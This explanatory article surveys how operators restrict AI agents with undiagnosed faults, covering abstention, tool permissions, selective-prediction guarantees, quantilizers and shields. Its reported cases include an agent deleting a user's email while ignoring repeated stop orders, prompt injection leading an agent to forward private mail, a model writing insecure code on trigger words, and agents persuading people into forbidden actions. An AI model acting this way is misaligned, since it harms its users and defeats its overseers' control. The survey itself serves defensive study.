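# Restricting what an AI model can do when the cause of its failure is unknown

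## What it means to restrict a model whose failure nobody can explain

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it take actions, such as sending a message, changing a file or moving money. When an agent does something harmful, the people who run it normally try to find the cause and remove it, but often they cannot find it. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights set during training, so there may be no line of code to correct. Even without an explanation for the failure, the operators can still restrict what the agent may output or do. They can have it decline some requests, block a kind of task, or take away a tool.

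Suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle staff requests, read and send email, and pay invoices. Sometimes the agent pays a genuine invoice in the right amount but sends the money to the wrong account. Staff have read the logs and compared the bad payments with the good ones, but found nothing that sets them apart. When they rerun a failed invoice, the agent usually pays it correctly. This is an undiagnosed failure, one that people have observed but whose cause is unknown or only suspected.

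The office is imaginary, but something similar has happened. In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Customers paid through Venmo, a payment app, and for a time the agent told them to send money to an account it had hallucinated, or made up.

### Three ways to shrink the action space

The action space is the set of outputs and actions that a system can produce in a given deployment. For the office agent, it includes every reply the agent can write, every email to any address, and every payment that the bank will accept. A restriction is any change that removes something from that set without changing the model's weights. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, formalizes this idea. The operator lists the permitted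 repairs, such as restarting a server, and divides them into low-risk and high-risk actions. The agent proposes actions, and the surrounding system decides which to permit and when. Candidate actions are ranked by a weighted score, but any action that fails a hard check is rejected regardless of its score.

Abstention means declining to answer or act on a particular input. For example, the office agent still pays most invoices but passes doubtful ones to a clerk, such as those where the supplier's bank details have changed since the last payment. The company keeps most of the agent's benefit. But abstention needs some signal of doubt, and with an undiagnosed failure nobody can be sure that the bad payments will look doubtful beforehand. Tolerating some needless hand-overs is still easier to justify for agents than for chatbots. According to *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a chatbot's mistake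 is a misstatement that somebody can correct, while an agent's mistake changes something outside the conversation, and later steps build on it. Once the office agent has paid the wrong account, it may also mark the invoice as settled and write to the supplier to confirm.

Capability gating blocks a whole type of task or subject, either for everyone or for all but approved users. The company could have the office agent accept payment requests only from two people in the finance department. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, an incident-response framework for advanced models, point out that a list of approved users lets a developer keep serving known customers while cutting off everyone else, even when it cannot tell who is causing the trouble. That reasoning fits misuse better than it fits the office agent, whose error comes from the model and would also occur with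 the finance department's requests. Gating helps here only because the agent handles fewer payments and the people requesting them are likely to check them.

A tool permission is a rule about which tools an agent may call and with what arguments, and software outside the model enforces it. The company could remove the payment tool entirely, or keep it and allow payments only to accounts in the supplier register. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, supports both kinds of rule. A rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's context, while a narrower rule leaves the tool visible and blocks matching calls when the model attempts them. The narrower rule keeps the tool more useful but is easier to get wrong. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a rule against one form of a command can miss other forms, so it is not a security boundary around the program.

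All of these restrictions make a model less useful by preventing legitimate work, delaying it or making it more expensive. The developers in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how people who build agent products handle risk, had experienced this loss. One spoke of "limiting the problem space", and another of constraining the agent to "easier problems". Such controls made their agents less flexible, narrowed what the agents could do, or brought human overseers back in.

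### Restriction beside the other responses

The company could instead try to repair the agent, retrain it, go back to an older version, or switch it off.

Diagnosis and repair requires the most knowledge, because someone must find the cause and confirm it. This may take an hour if the fault is in a corrupted supplier table, but it may never succeed if the fault is in the model. Retraining means changing the model's weights to remove the failure. The developer can retrain without knowing the cause, but the process is slow because it involves collecting examples of right and wrong behaviour, running the training and testing the result.

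Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the model or of its training run. It is quick if that version is still available, but it works only if that version lacked the failure, and when the failure is undiagnosed, developers may not know whether it did. Under the scheme proposed by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, a developer may also withdraw previous versions when it is unclear whether reverting would solve the problem. Withdrawing the whole system requires no knowledge of the failure and takes effect immediately, but users lose the entire service. O'Brien and colleagues expect this to hurt customers more than a targeted restriction would. They note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on either model.

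Their list of capability restrictions also includes fine-tuning a model to remove a dangerous skill. Fine-tuning belongs with retraining because it changes the weights, which can alter the model's behaviour anywhere, while a tool permission affects only what the model does through that tool.

Restricting a model is as quick as changing a setting. It takes more work than withdrawing the model and far less than repairing it, and the restriction can stay in place during retraining or the search for a cause. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier AI Incident*, a guide to the order of work after an incident, recommends preserving the evidence first, before a preferred explanation becomes the official account, and pausing access to the affected part of the model while the team examines the behaviour. The company has to secure its logs before it removes the payment tool, because afterwards there will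 be no more wrong payments to study. It should also decide early what evidence it needs before restoring the tool.

### What the operator knows

"Nobody can explain it" covers several states of knowledge, and the right restriction differs between them.

The trigger for the office agent's failure is unknown. *Project Vend* describes a similar episode. Over two days in the spring of 2025, the shop agent hallucinated a conversation with a person who did not exist, then claimed that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It later returned to normal. Anthropic could not establish what had triggered the episode or exactly how it ended. An operator who does not know the trigger cannot sort safe inputs from unsafe ones, and so has to restrict the action for every input.

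Sometimes people know what triggers a failure but not the mechanism behind it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) documents such a case in DeepSeek-R1, a language model made in China that wrote less secure code when the prompt touched on topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. CrowdStrike, a security company, gave the model 50 programming tasks under 121 configurations of trigger words, five times each, for a total of 30,250 runs, and graded the answers for vulnerability on a scale from 1 to 5. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, the trigger words could make insecure code 50% more likely. An operator who knows the trigger words can have the model abstain on prompts that contain them and send those prompts elsewhere. But CrowdStrike could only find triggers among the words it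 tried, and there may be others.

CrowdStrike also suspected a cause but did not confirm it. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* quotes the company's suggestion that training the model to follow party values had unintentionally taught it to associate those words with negative characteristics. An unconfirmed suspicion like this is a poor basis for deciding what to restrict. If the office staff suspect one supplier's invoice template and block payments only to that supplier, the failure will continue everywhere else if they are wrong. Until someone confirms the cause, it is safer to base the restriction on the harm people have seen and use the suspicion to guide the investigation.

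Finally, people may understand the cause of a failure and still be unable to remove it. The standard example is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that somebody has planted in an email or a web page. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* that a language model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions, and only predicts the next piece of text. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* therefore treats the attack as a lasting risk, and advises designers to focus on constraining what the system does through deterministic safeguards, which contain no language model.

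A good deal of the research on restrictions comes from work on prompt injection, which leaves the operator in the same position as an undiagnosed failure, though it is not strictly one. This research applies fairly well to accidents because they involve no attacker searching for gaps in a limit. A limit that stops a hijacked agent from paying a stranger should therefore also stop a malfunctioning one.

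### The boundary has to contain the harm

An operator can restrict an agent without knowing why it fails, but has to know where the failure causes harm. Let *H* be the set of actions through which the failure causes harm, and *R* the set of actions the operator removes. The restriction contains the failure if *H* ⊆ *R*, whatever the cause. Any harmful actions left outside *R* contribute to the residual risk, which is the expected harm that remains after the restriction. If *R* includes actions outside *H*, the restriction also blocks legitimate work. The office staff cannot recognise a wrong payment in advance, so they can be sure of containing the failure only by blocking all payments. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the agent errs and how much its correct payments save.

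*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) takes the principle from the management of people, where one controls what an agent can do rather than what it thinks. OWASP, a community that publishes guidance on software security, also disregards causes when it defines one type of vulnerability. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions in response to faulty output, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". In one example, an assistant has to summarise incoming mail, but its plug-in can also send mail, so a malicious message can make it forward private information. The developer could choose a plug-in that cannot send mail, log in to the mail service with read-only rights, or have a person press "send" on every draft. Excessive agency ranks third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list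 of top risks, the first edition that OWASP (2026) weighed against a large body of real incidents.

Finding *H* takes more thought than the office example suggests. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes considering the stakes of an agent's actions, whether anyone can reverse them, and how much freedom the design gives the agent. It classes both financial transactions and sent messages as irreversible. The office agent does both, but the wrong payments have drawn attention only to its transactions.

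In the shop, the false account reached customers through ordinary messages, and Anthropic's description of the agent's tools includes none for making payments. If the company takes away its office agent's payment tool, the agent may still email a clerk the wrong bank details, and the clerk may type them in. That would be substitution, the same failure reappearing through an action that the restriction left open. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* describes a more deliberate version, in which an agent that cannot take a forbidden action emails a person and persuades them to take it. The office agent could cause substitution by mistake if the clerk trusts its email.

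Some failures cannot be blocked without also blocking the model's useful output. The flaws from DeepSeek-R1 are in the code its users want from it, and taking away its tools would not remove them. In other systems, the harmful action is separate, but software has trouble distinguishing it from harmless ones. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) discusses agents that operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. Rules at that level are brittle, because a click that pays an invoice may look much like a click that opens one. The paper points to a design that instead checks the messages between browser and website, which show what an action means. An office agent with a dedicated payment tool, which takes an account number and an amount, is much easier to restrict than one that uses the bank's website.

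### Asking the model and enforcing the limit

The company might tell its agent to ask before paying anyone. Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, tried something similar with OpenClaw, an agent she had connected to her email. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts that she had told it to confirm before acting. The agent followed this instruction on a small test mailbox, but on her full inbox it started deleting messages. By Yue's account, summarised in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the instruction was lost when the software condensed a long conversation to make room for more. Repeated orders to stop had no effect, and she had to shut the agent down at the computer that ran it. A mail server configured to block deletions would have blocked them even after the instruction was lost.

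Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, compared prompt instructions with an external filter in adversarial scenarios. Three models that could see forbidden tools chose them in 48–68% of scenarios, despite explicit instructions not to. Listing the allowed tools in the prompt reduced the rate to 4–37%, depending on the model. When a filter outside the model withheld the forbidden tools, the rate was zero. The scenarios were designed to mislead, so these percentages don't estimate how often an office agent would disregard an instruction in ordinary use. The zero follows from the design, since a model cannot call a tool through a filter that withholds it, and it holds only as long as the filter is correct.

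Training a model never to do something works more like an instruction than a filter. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues describe the result as a statistical guarantee that depends on the inputs and the context. They add that a monitor that is right 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. Using a second language model to guard the first has the same problem. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, does not count enforcement as deterministic where a language model generates the enforcement code, because that model can also vary in its output and follow injected instructions. Ordinary software does not guarantee correct enforcement by itself either, and none of the systems in the review came with a proof of it.

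Instructions are still useful. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) recommends training models to hesitate and giving them an easy way to ask the user, with a hard boundary in case both fail. A model that asks about a doubtful invoice saves the clerk more trouble than a payment system that rejects it without explanation. But human approval also has limits. OpenAI cautions that people who must approve many actions have less time to consider each, and a clerk who has confirmed a long run of correct payments may approve an incorrect one.

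Enforcement also makes a model less useful when the rule is incomplete. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), which compares these defences, starts from the hypothesis that gaps in the policy cause most of the usefulness lost under deterministic enforcement. In the office, a new supplier can't be paid until somebody adds it to the register, because the payment service rejects every account outside the register, whatever the model outputs. The service will still pay the wrong supplier if that supplier is on the register.

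## Theory: what abstention can and cannot guarantee

Abstention might catch some of the wrong payments that a supplier register lets through. Since the 1950s, researchers have studied when a system should decline to answer. Their results show what an operator can expect from abstention when nobody knows the cause of the errors.

### When to decline

Suppose a right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and declining has a loss of *d*, a number between 0 and 1. If the system is right with probability *p*, answering has an average loss of 1 − *p*, so the system should answer only when 1 − *p* ≤ *d*, or equivalently *p* ≥ 1 − *d*. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes this rule, known as Chow's rule. If a clerk needs three minutes to handle an invoice, and recovering a wrong payment takes an hour, *d* is 3/60, or 0.05. The office agent should then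 pay only those invoices that it has at least a 95% chance of paying correctly.

Nobody knows *p*, so the operator has to use an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. After an undiagnosed failure, the estimates are likely to be wrong because they usually come from the failing model or from records that predate the failure.

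*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) also lets a language model abstain at any point in its reasoning. A right final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns a fixed reward *r*, which in Chow's terms is 1 − *d*. In the simplest version, the model stops as soon as its chance of eventually succeeding drops below *r*. Davidov and colleagues prove that this never lowers the expected reward compared with the same model without abstention. It can earn less than a rule that waits until a set point before deciding, because some unpromising attempts recover. The proofs assume that the true chance of success is known, but in practice a small network has to estimate it from the model's internal states. The fixed reward also suits reasoning better than action. Abandoning a half-finished proof does no harm, but stopping an agent after it has sent money doesn't reverse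 the transfer.

### Coverage and selective risk

Chow's rule requires a price for errors, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, note that in many applications a meaningful price is hard to find. An operator can instead fix an acceptable error rate and answer as many inputs as that allows. This takes two quantities, which El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define formally. Let *g*(*x*) be 1 if the system answers input *x* and 0 if it abstains, and let *ℓ* be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With E standing for the average over all inputs,

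coverage: φ = E[*g*(*x*)]

selective risk: *R* = E[*ℓ* · *g*(*x*)] / φ

Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Most systems compute a confidence score for each input and answer when the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be correct, lowers selective risk. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold.

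The area under the curve (AURC) condenses it to one number. Rank *N* test inputs from most to least confident, and let *R*₍ᵢ₎ be the error rate among the top *i*. In the form that *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses,

AURC = (1/*N*) · (*R*₍₁₎ + *R*₍₂₎ + … + *R*₍*N*₎)

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the area under the risk-coverage curve as the average selective risk over evenly spaced levels of coverage, so a lower area is better. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out that a worthless confidence score rejects inputs at random, which leaves selective risk at the overall error rate however much the system abstains. The area is useful for comparing confidence scores before anyone has picked a threshold, but an operator who has already chosen 60% coverage should look at the selective risk at 60%.

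El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, under strong conditions, a system can avoid all errors by abstaining. Their learner has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is always right. It keeps every rule that fits its training examples and answers only where all the remaining rules agree. It never errs, and the share of inputs it rejects shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of examples. With an infinite list, there is no longer a guarantee on how many inputs it will answer. Even for rules as simple as a straight boundary between two classes, some distributions of inputs force the learner to reject everything. The whole argument also requires a perfect rule on the list, which nobody can assume for a language model that fails for unknown reasons.

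### When the errors come with high confidence

Suppose a model's confidence score sorts 1,000 questions into three bands. The model gets 12 of the 600 questions in the most confident band wrong (2%), 25 of the 250 in the middle band (10%) and 60 of the 150 in the least confident band (40%), for a total of 97 errors. Now suppose an undiagnosed fault adds 20 errors to the most confident band.

| Bands answered | Coverage | Errors before the fault | Errors after the fault |
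|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 100% | 97 (9.7%) | 117 (11.7%) |
| Top two | 85% | 37 (4.4%) | 57 (6.7%) |
| Top only | 60% | 12 (2.0%) | 32 (5.3%) |

Before the fault, abstention works well. Declining 15% of the questions cuts the error rate by more than half, and declining 40% cuts it to about a fifth of its original value. After the fault, declining the same 400 questions removes the same 85 errors and none of the new ones. The fault accounts for 17% of the errors at full coverage and 63% at 60% coverage, so a more cautious threshold increases the fault's share of the remaining errors. If the order within each band is random, the area under the curve nearly doubles, from about 0.031 to 0.061, while the overall error rate rises by only a fifth.

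Abstention works only on failures that lower the confidence score, so raising the threshold further does not help. If the extra errors are spread evenly across the top band, the error rate remains 5.3% at 50% coverage or at 20%. If they all fall among the 200 questions with the highest scores, answering only those 200 gives about 24 errors, or 12%.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a real system falls short of one that ranks its answers perfectly. With perfect ranking, a model that is right on 88.3% of the questions, as this one is after the fault, could answer 88.3% of them without a single error. They trace the shortfall to five sources:

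- noise in the data that no model could predict
- the limits of the model itself
- ranking error, where confident mistakes sit among correct answers
- chance variation in a finite sample
- a remainder that includes imperfect training and changes in the data

The fault in the example shows up as ranking error. A common remedy for overconfidence is to rescale the scores so that answers marked "98% sure" are right 98% of the time. Rabanser and Papernot find that this does little for abstention, because it rarely changes the order of the answers. A score that draws on different information does help, such as one that uses richer features of the input or the outputs of several different models, though models with the same fault would still give the same wrong answer.

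Rescaling cannot pick out the 20 bad answers, but the operator can use the corrected probabilities to see that the top band is no longer worth answering. With *d* at 0.05, Chow's rule requires 95% accuracy. Before the fault, the model gets 98% of the top band right, so the rule accepts it. Afterwards the model gets only 94.7% right, so a system with corrected probabilities would decline all 1,000 questions, while one with the old probabilities would go on answering 600 of them.

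### Setting a threshold from held-out data

In the example, the error rates are known. In practice, an operator has to estimate them from calibration data, which are inputs with known correct answers that were not used to train the model.

Geifman and El-Yaniv rank the calibration cases by confidence and search for the lowest threshold that meets a target error rate. At each threshold they try, they count the cases the system would answer, *n*, and the errors among them, *k*. They then solve for the largest true error rate *b* that could plausibly have produced so few errors:

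Σ (from *j* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *j*) · *b*ʲ · (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases out of *n*, and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong about the bound. If 12 of 600 answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 2%. With δ = 0.05, *b* is then about 3.2%, and this is the rate the operator can guarantee. Because the search tries several thresholds, the method divides δ among them. The error rate at the threshold in use is then within the bound with probability at least 1 − δ. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the right label would be missing from the model's five best guesses at most 2% of the time, at almost 60% coverage.

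Many newer abstention schemes build on conformal prediction, a related family of methods. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains it with an example of about 500 calibration cases. For a model that chooses among fixed options, the operator scores each case as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means the right answer got a low probability. With exactly 500 cases and a 90% target, the operator takes the 451st smallest score as the cutoff. On a new question, the system scores each option the same way and keeps every option at or below the cutoff.

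The resulting set contains the right answer with a probability between 90% and 90.2%, whatever the model or data. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 500, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking, so its chance of being among the lowest 451 is 451/501, or 90.02%.

A poor score leaves this promise intact and makes it useless, as Angelopoulos and Bates explain, because the sets have to include many wrong options to reach 90%. An operator could turn the sets into abstention by answering only when a set holds a single option. But the 90% is an average over all sets, large and small, and gives no error rate for the single-option ones. (Papers on conformal prediction call this 90% "coverage", which has nothing to do with the share of inputs answered.)

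Conformal risk control extends the method from sets to other kinds of loss. It chooses a threshold that keeps the expected loss below a target α, and the standard proof requires that the loss only rise or only fall as the threshold increases. Selective risk can do both, because accepting another correct answer lowers it and accepting another wrong answer raises it. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, warns that the original guarantee can then fail arbitrarily badly. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, construct an exact case in which an existing method picks the most permissive threshold that looks safe on the calibration data and exceeds the target error rate, even though the data never change.

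Angelopoulos repairs the guarantee by adding a margin that depends on how stable the threshold is. *K* is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking when calibration cases are left out one at a time. With *n* calibration cases, the expected loss can exceed the target α by at most 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[*K*] / (*n* + 1). Wang and colleagues show that this margin must be divided by coverage to give an error rate among the answers. With 1,000 cases, a 5% target and an average *K* of 10, the margin is 1.9 percentage points. At 60% coverage it becomes 3.2 points, so the operator can promise only that the error rate among the answers will be at most about 8.2%. The threshold tends to move more when the score ranks answers badly.

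To meet the target exactly, Wang and colleagues start from a threshold already known to be safe and lower it only a little. In the 1,000-question example, before the fault, suppose the operator knows that answering the top band is safe and sets a target of 5%. With 1,000 calibration cases, one of their certificates allows the threshold to drop only far enough to include at most 18 more of them. Answering the whole middle band of 250 as well would have met the target, at 4.4%.

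Their guarantee, like the conformal ones before it, holds only on average over many hypothetical rounds of calibration and use. An operator calibrates once, and the resulting threshold may be worse than average. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound suits this situation better because it limits the chance that the calibration sample is misleading.

### Changed inputs and new faults

All of these guarantees assume that future inputs resemble the calibration data. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the calibration cases and the new case does not depend on their order. Geifman and El-Yaniv make the slightly stronger assumption that every case is drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

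A change in the mix of inputs alone can invalidate this guarantee. Suppose the system answers the top two bands, with an error rate of 4.4%. Harder questions then become more common, so that its 850 answers include 250 from the top band and 600 from the middle one. The model's error rate within each band is unchanged, but it now makes 65 errors, or 7.6%.

Some methods allow for such a shift. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, control the risk among the cases where a system trusts its model, and extend their method from exchangeable data to shifted data. Rabanser and Papernot recommend giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs. Reweighting requires some idea of how the inputs have changed, and it corrects only for changes in the mix of inputs. If the model has begun to fail on the same kinds of question it used to get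 right, the old calibration data don't include the new errors, so reweighting can't account for them. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds on held-out data and explicitly claims no conformal guarantee under shift.

The error estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the operator collected the calibration data before or after the fault began. With a threshold set before the fault, the operator in the example would expect an error rate of about 2% but get 5.3%. Data collected afterward would include the new errors and show that 60% coverage misses a 5% target. If the errors are spread evenly across the top band, every lower coverage would miss it too, and the system should abstain on everything. The operator can learn this without knowing the cause, as long as someone checks a sample of recent answers.

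Even a fresh sample can miss rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 inputs, a calibration set of 500 has a 95% chance of containing no instance of it. That may be tolerable when the fault is a wrong answer to a trivia question, but in an agent that moves money, one instance may do serious damage while barely changing the average error rate.

### Small groups

An average can also hide a group for which the system nearly always fails. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions come with a 95% guarantee. The guarantee could hold over all patients even if every prediction for patients under 25 were wrong, as long as enough of the predictions for older patients were right. Similarly, the office agent could meet a 5% error target while getting every invoice of one type wrong, if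 that type made up 4% of the invoices it pays and it made almost no mistakes on the rest.

Ideally the guarantee would hold for each input separately. Without assumptions about the data, no useful guarantee of this kind is possible, because something unusual could always happen at exactly that input. Barber and colleagues recount proofs that, for continuous data, a method with such a guarantee would have to give prediction intervals of infinite expected length.

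Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker guarantee, which applies to every group that makes up at least a share *s* of the population. One way to get it is to lower the overall target error rate from α to α*s*, since even if all the errors fell in one group of that size, its error rate would be at most α. For a 5% error rate in every group of at least 10%, the overall rate has to be 0.5%, so the method needs 99.5% intervals instead of 95% ones. They prove that no method can do essentially better if the groups can be arbitrary. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) surveys the weaker guarantees that researchers have pursued since.

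The problem is easier for an operator who can name the groups in advance and set a separate threshold for each. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) arranges the groups in a tree, with all inputs at the root and finer groups, such as the hard questions in one subject, at the leaves. The system tries the threshold of the finest group first and falls back on broader ones. When the mix of groups shifted, a single global threshold exceeded its error budget in up to 47% of trials. With the tree of thresholds, two of the three language models tested stayed within the budget in all 500 trials on one set of exam questions.

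Those two models answered 22 to 37 percentage points fewer questions than under the global threshold. The method also needs labelled examples for every group, and Salem and colleagues leave out any group with fewer than 30. Thirty answers without an error show only that the true error rate is below 9.5%, at 95% confidence. For the guarantee to hold in five groups at once, each group needs 99% confidence, and showing an error rate below 10% then takes 44 answers without an error. Their full proof applies to a version that divides the calibration data between the levels of the tree, which leaves less data for each level. They mainly use a version that reuses the data and loses some of the guarantee.

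Grouping questions can make abstention work in the 1,000-question example, if the operator finds the right group. Suppose that all 20 extra errors fall among 60 top-band questions on one recognisable subject. The error rate on that subject would be about 35%, so with a separate threshold for the subject, the system would abstain on those questions. It could still answer the other 540 questions in the top band with a 2% error rate, and coverage would fall by six percentage points.

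When the trigger is unknown, the operator doesn't know which groups to define but could still group questions by something general, such as difficulty. Salem and colleagues do this at one level of their tree, and when they removed that level, violations returned to 11%, the rate under the global threshold. But if the operator estimates difficulty from the model's own behaviour, a fault that leaves the model confident would put its errors in the easy group, among the questions the model answers best.

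## Theory: what limiting the available actions can guarantee

Limiting a model's actions can work even when the model is confident and wrong, which is when abstention fails, because the limit doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Researchers in AI safety, formal verification, economics and computer security have proved what such limits can guarantee. None of their results requires knowing what caused the fault, but each requires knowing something else, such as a safe source of actions or which outcomes to avoid.

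### Choosing at random from trusted actions

Suppose the company has a record of how its clerks handled thousands of invoices before it bought the agent. The clerks' habits form a base distribution, which assigns a probability γ(*a*) to each possible action *a*. A quantilizer ranks the actions by some score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to γ. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this design, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as a compromise between a human and a machine that always takes the highest-scoring action.

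Discarding the rest of the distribution makes each remaining action more likely, by a factor of at most 1/*q*. Let *Q*(*a*) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action *a*, and let *c*(*a*) be the harm that the action causes, which is zero or more. Then

E_Q[*c*] = Σ *Q*(*a*) · *c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (γ(*a*)/*q*) · *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) · E_γ[*c*]

The selection does not depend on the harm *c*, so the bound holds for any kind of harm, including one that nobody has thought of. If one in 1,000 of the clerks' actions causes harm and *q* is 0.1, the quantilizer causes harm at most one time in 100. An agent that always takes the top-scoring action has no such bound, because it will take a harmful action every time if that action has the highest score.

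The bound doesn't depend on the score either, which is useful when the score comes from a failing model. The company could sample 100 actions from the clerks' usual behavior, have the suspect agent rank them, and let a small program pick one of the top ten at random. Even the worst possible ranking could raise the chance of harm at most tenfold.

*When to use quantilization* explains Taylor's proof that no other strategy has a better guarantee. Suppose a strategy makes some action *t* times as likely as it is in the base distribution. If all the harm lies in that action, the strategy's expected harm is *t* times that of the base distribution. To limit the harm, the designer has to limit *t*, and the highest-scoring strategy within that limit is a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*t*. Subtracting a penalty from the score of unusual actions doesn't guarantee such a limit, because the agent still tends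 to settle on one action, which may be the harmful one.

The base distribution must already be safe. If the company used the failing agent's payments as the base, and 2% of them had gone wrong, the bound at *q* = 0.1 would be 20%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from, and cautions that changing the acceptable level of risk can seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. A quantilizer also cannot take any action that has zero probability in the base, however good it would be.

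The proof accounts for hidden harms but not for the loss of hidden benefits. If some clerks phone suppliers to check new bank details but the score rewards only speed, a quantilizer that keeps the fastest tenth of the clerks' actions would lose the phone calls. If unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only *q* = 1, which imitates the clerks, has a guarantee.

The bound also weakens over many steps. If each of 100 payments carries a 1-in-100 chance of harm, the company should expect one harmful payment, compared with an average of 0.1 for the clerks. The bound is weaker still for harm that takes several steps. Each choice can become ten times as likely, so a particular sequence of three choices can become 1,000 times as likely. A quantilizer that chooses once among whole plans keeps the factor at ten, but it improves on the clerks less than one that selects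 from the best tenth at every step.

### Blocking the way to unsafe states

An operator without a safe record of past actions may still be able to list what must never happen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to enforce such a list on agents that learn by trial and error, using a program called a shield that sits between the agent and its environment. The shield either offers the agent only safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. To build it, engineers need a precise specification of the forbidden outcomes and a simplified model of how the environment responds.

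Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and fill the tank.

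Alshiekh and colleagues compute these limits by treating the problem as a game between the controller and the environment. They find every state from which the environment can force a violation whatever the controller does. The shield then permits only actions that are certain to avoid those states. They prove that, given the model of the environment, the shield enforces the specification and blocks no more than necessary.

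The proof doesn't depend on the agent's inner workings, so an operator can put a shield around an agent that is already in use and has an unknown fault. Removing the shield later is riskier if the agent has kept learning while shielded. When the shield replaces unsafe choices without penalising them, nothing trains the agent to avoid them.

The guarantee covers only environments that behave as the model predicts. If the valve sticks open for five seconds, 10 litres can flow in, enough to overflow a tank that held 93 litres. The office agent's shield would have to prevent money from reaching an account that doesn't belong to the supplier, so it would need a correct record of who owns each account. It would also have to stop the agent from editing that record, because the agent could otherwise list the new account as the supplier's, and a payment to it would pass the check.

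A shield of this kind blocks any action that has even a tiny chance of leading to a forbidden state. If every payment might be misdirected, it blocks all payments. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies shields that tolerate a set amount of risk, and proves that in some environments no shield can keep every agent within the limit without also interfering with agents that already respect it.

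To prove this, suppose a coin toss sends an agent to room A or room B. In each room it can take a safe action or one that is certain to cause harm, and the operator tolerates a 50% chance of harm overall. An agent that takes the harmful action in only one of the rooms stays within the limit, but an agent that takes it in both always causes harm. The shield's decision depends only on the room the agent has entered, so it cannot distinguish between these agents. If it blocks the harmful action in either room, it interferes with an acceptable agent, but if it never blocks the action, it allows the agent that always causes harm.

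Some earlier shields judge each action separately and block it if its chance of harm is too far above that of the safest alternative. Heck and colleagues show that this doesn't guarantee any limit on the overall chance of harm, because individually acceptable risks can add up. For example, a 1% chance of harm at each step becomes a 63% chance over 100 steps.

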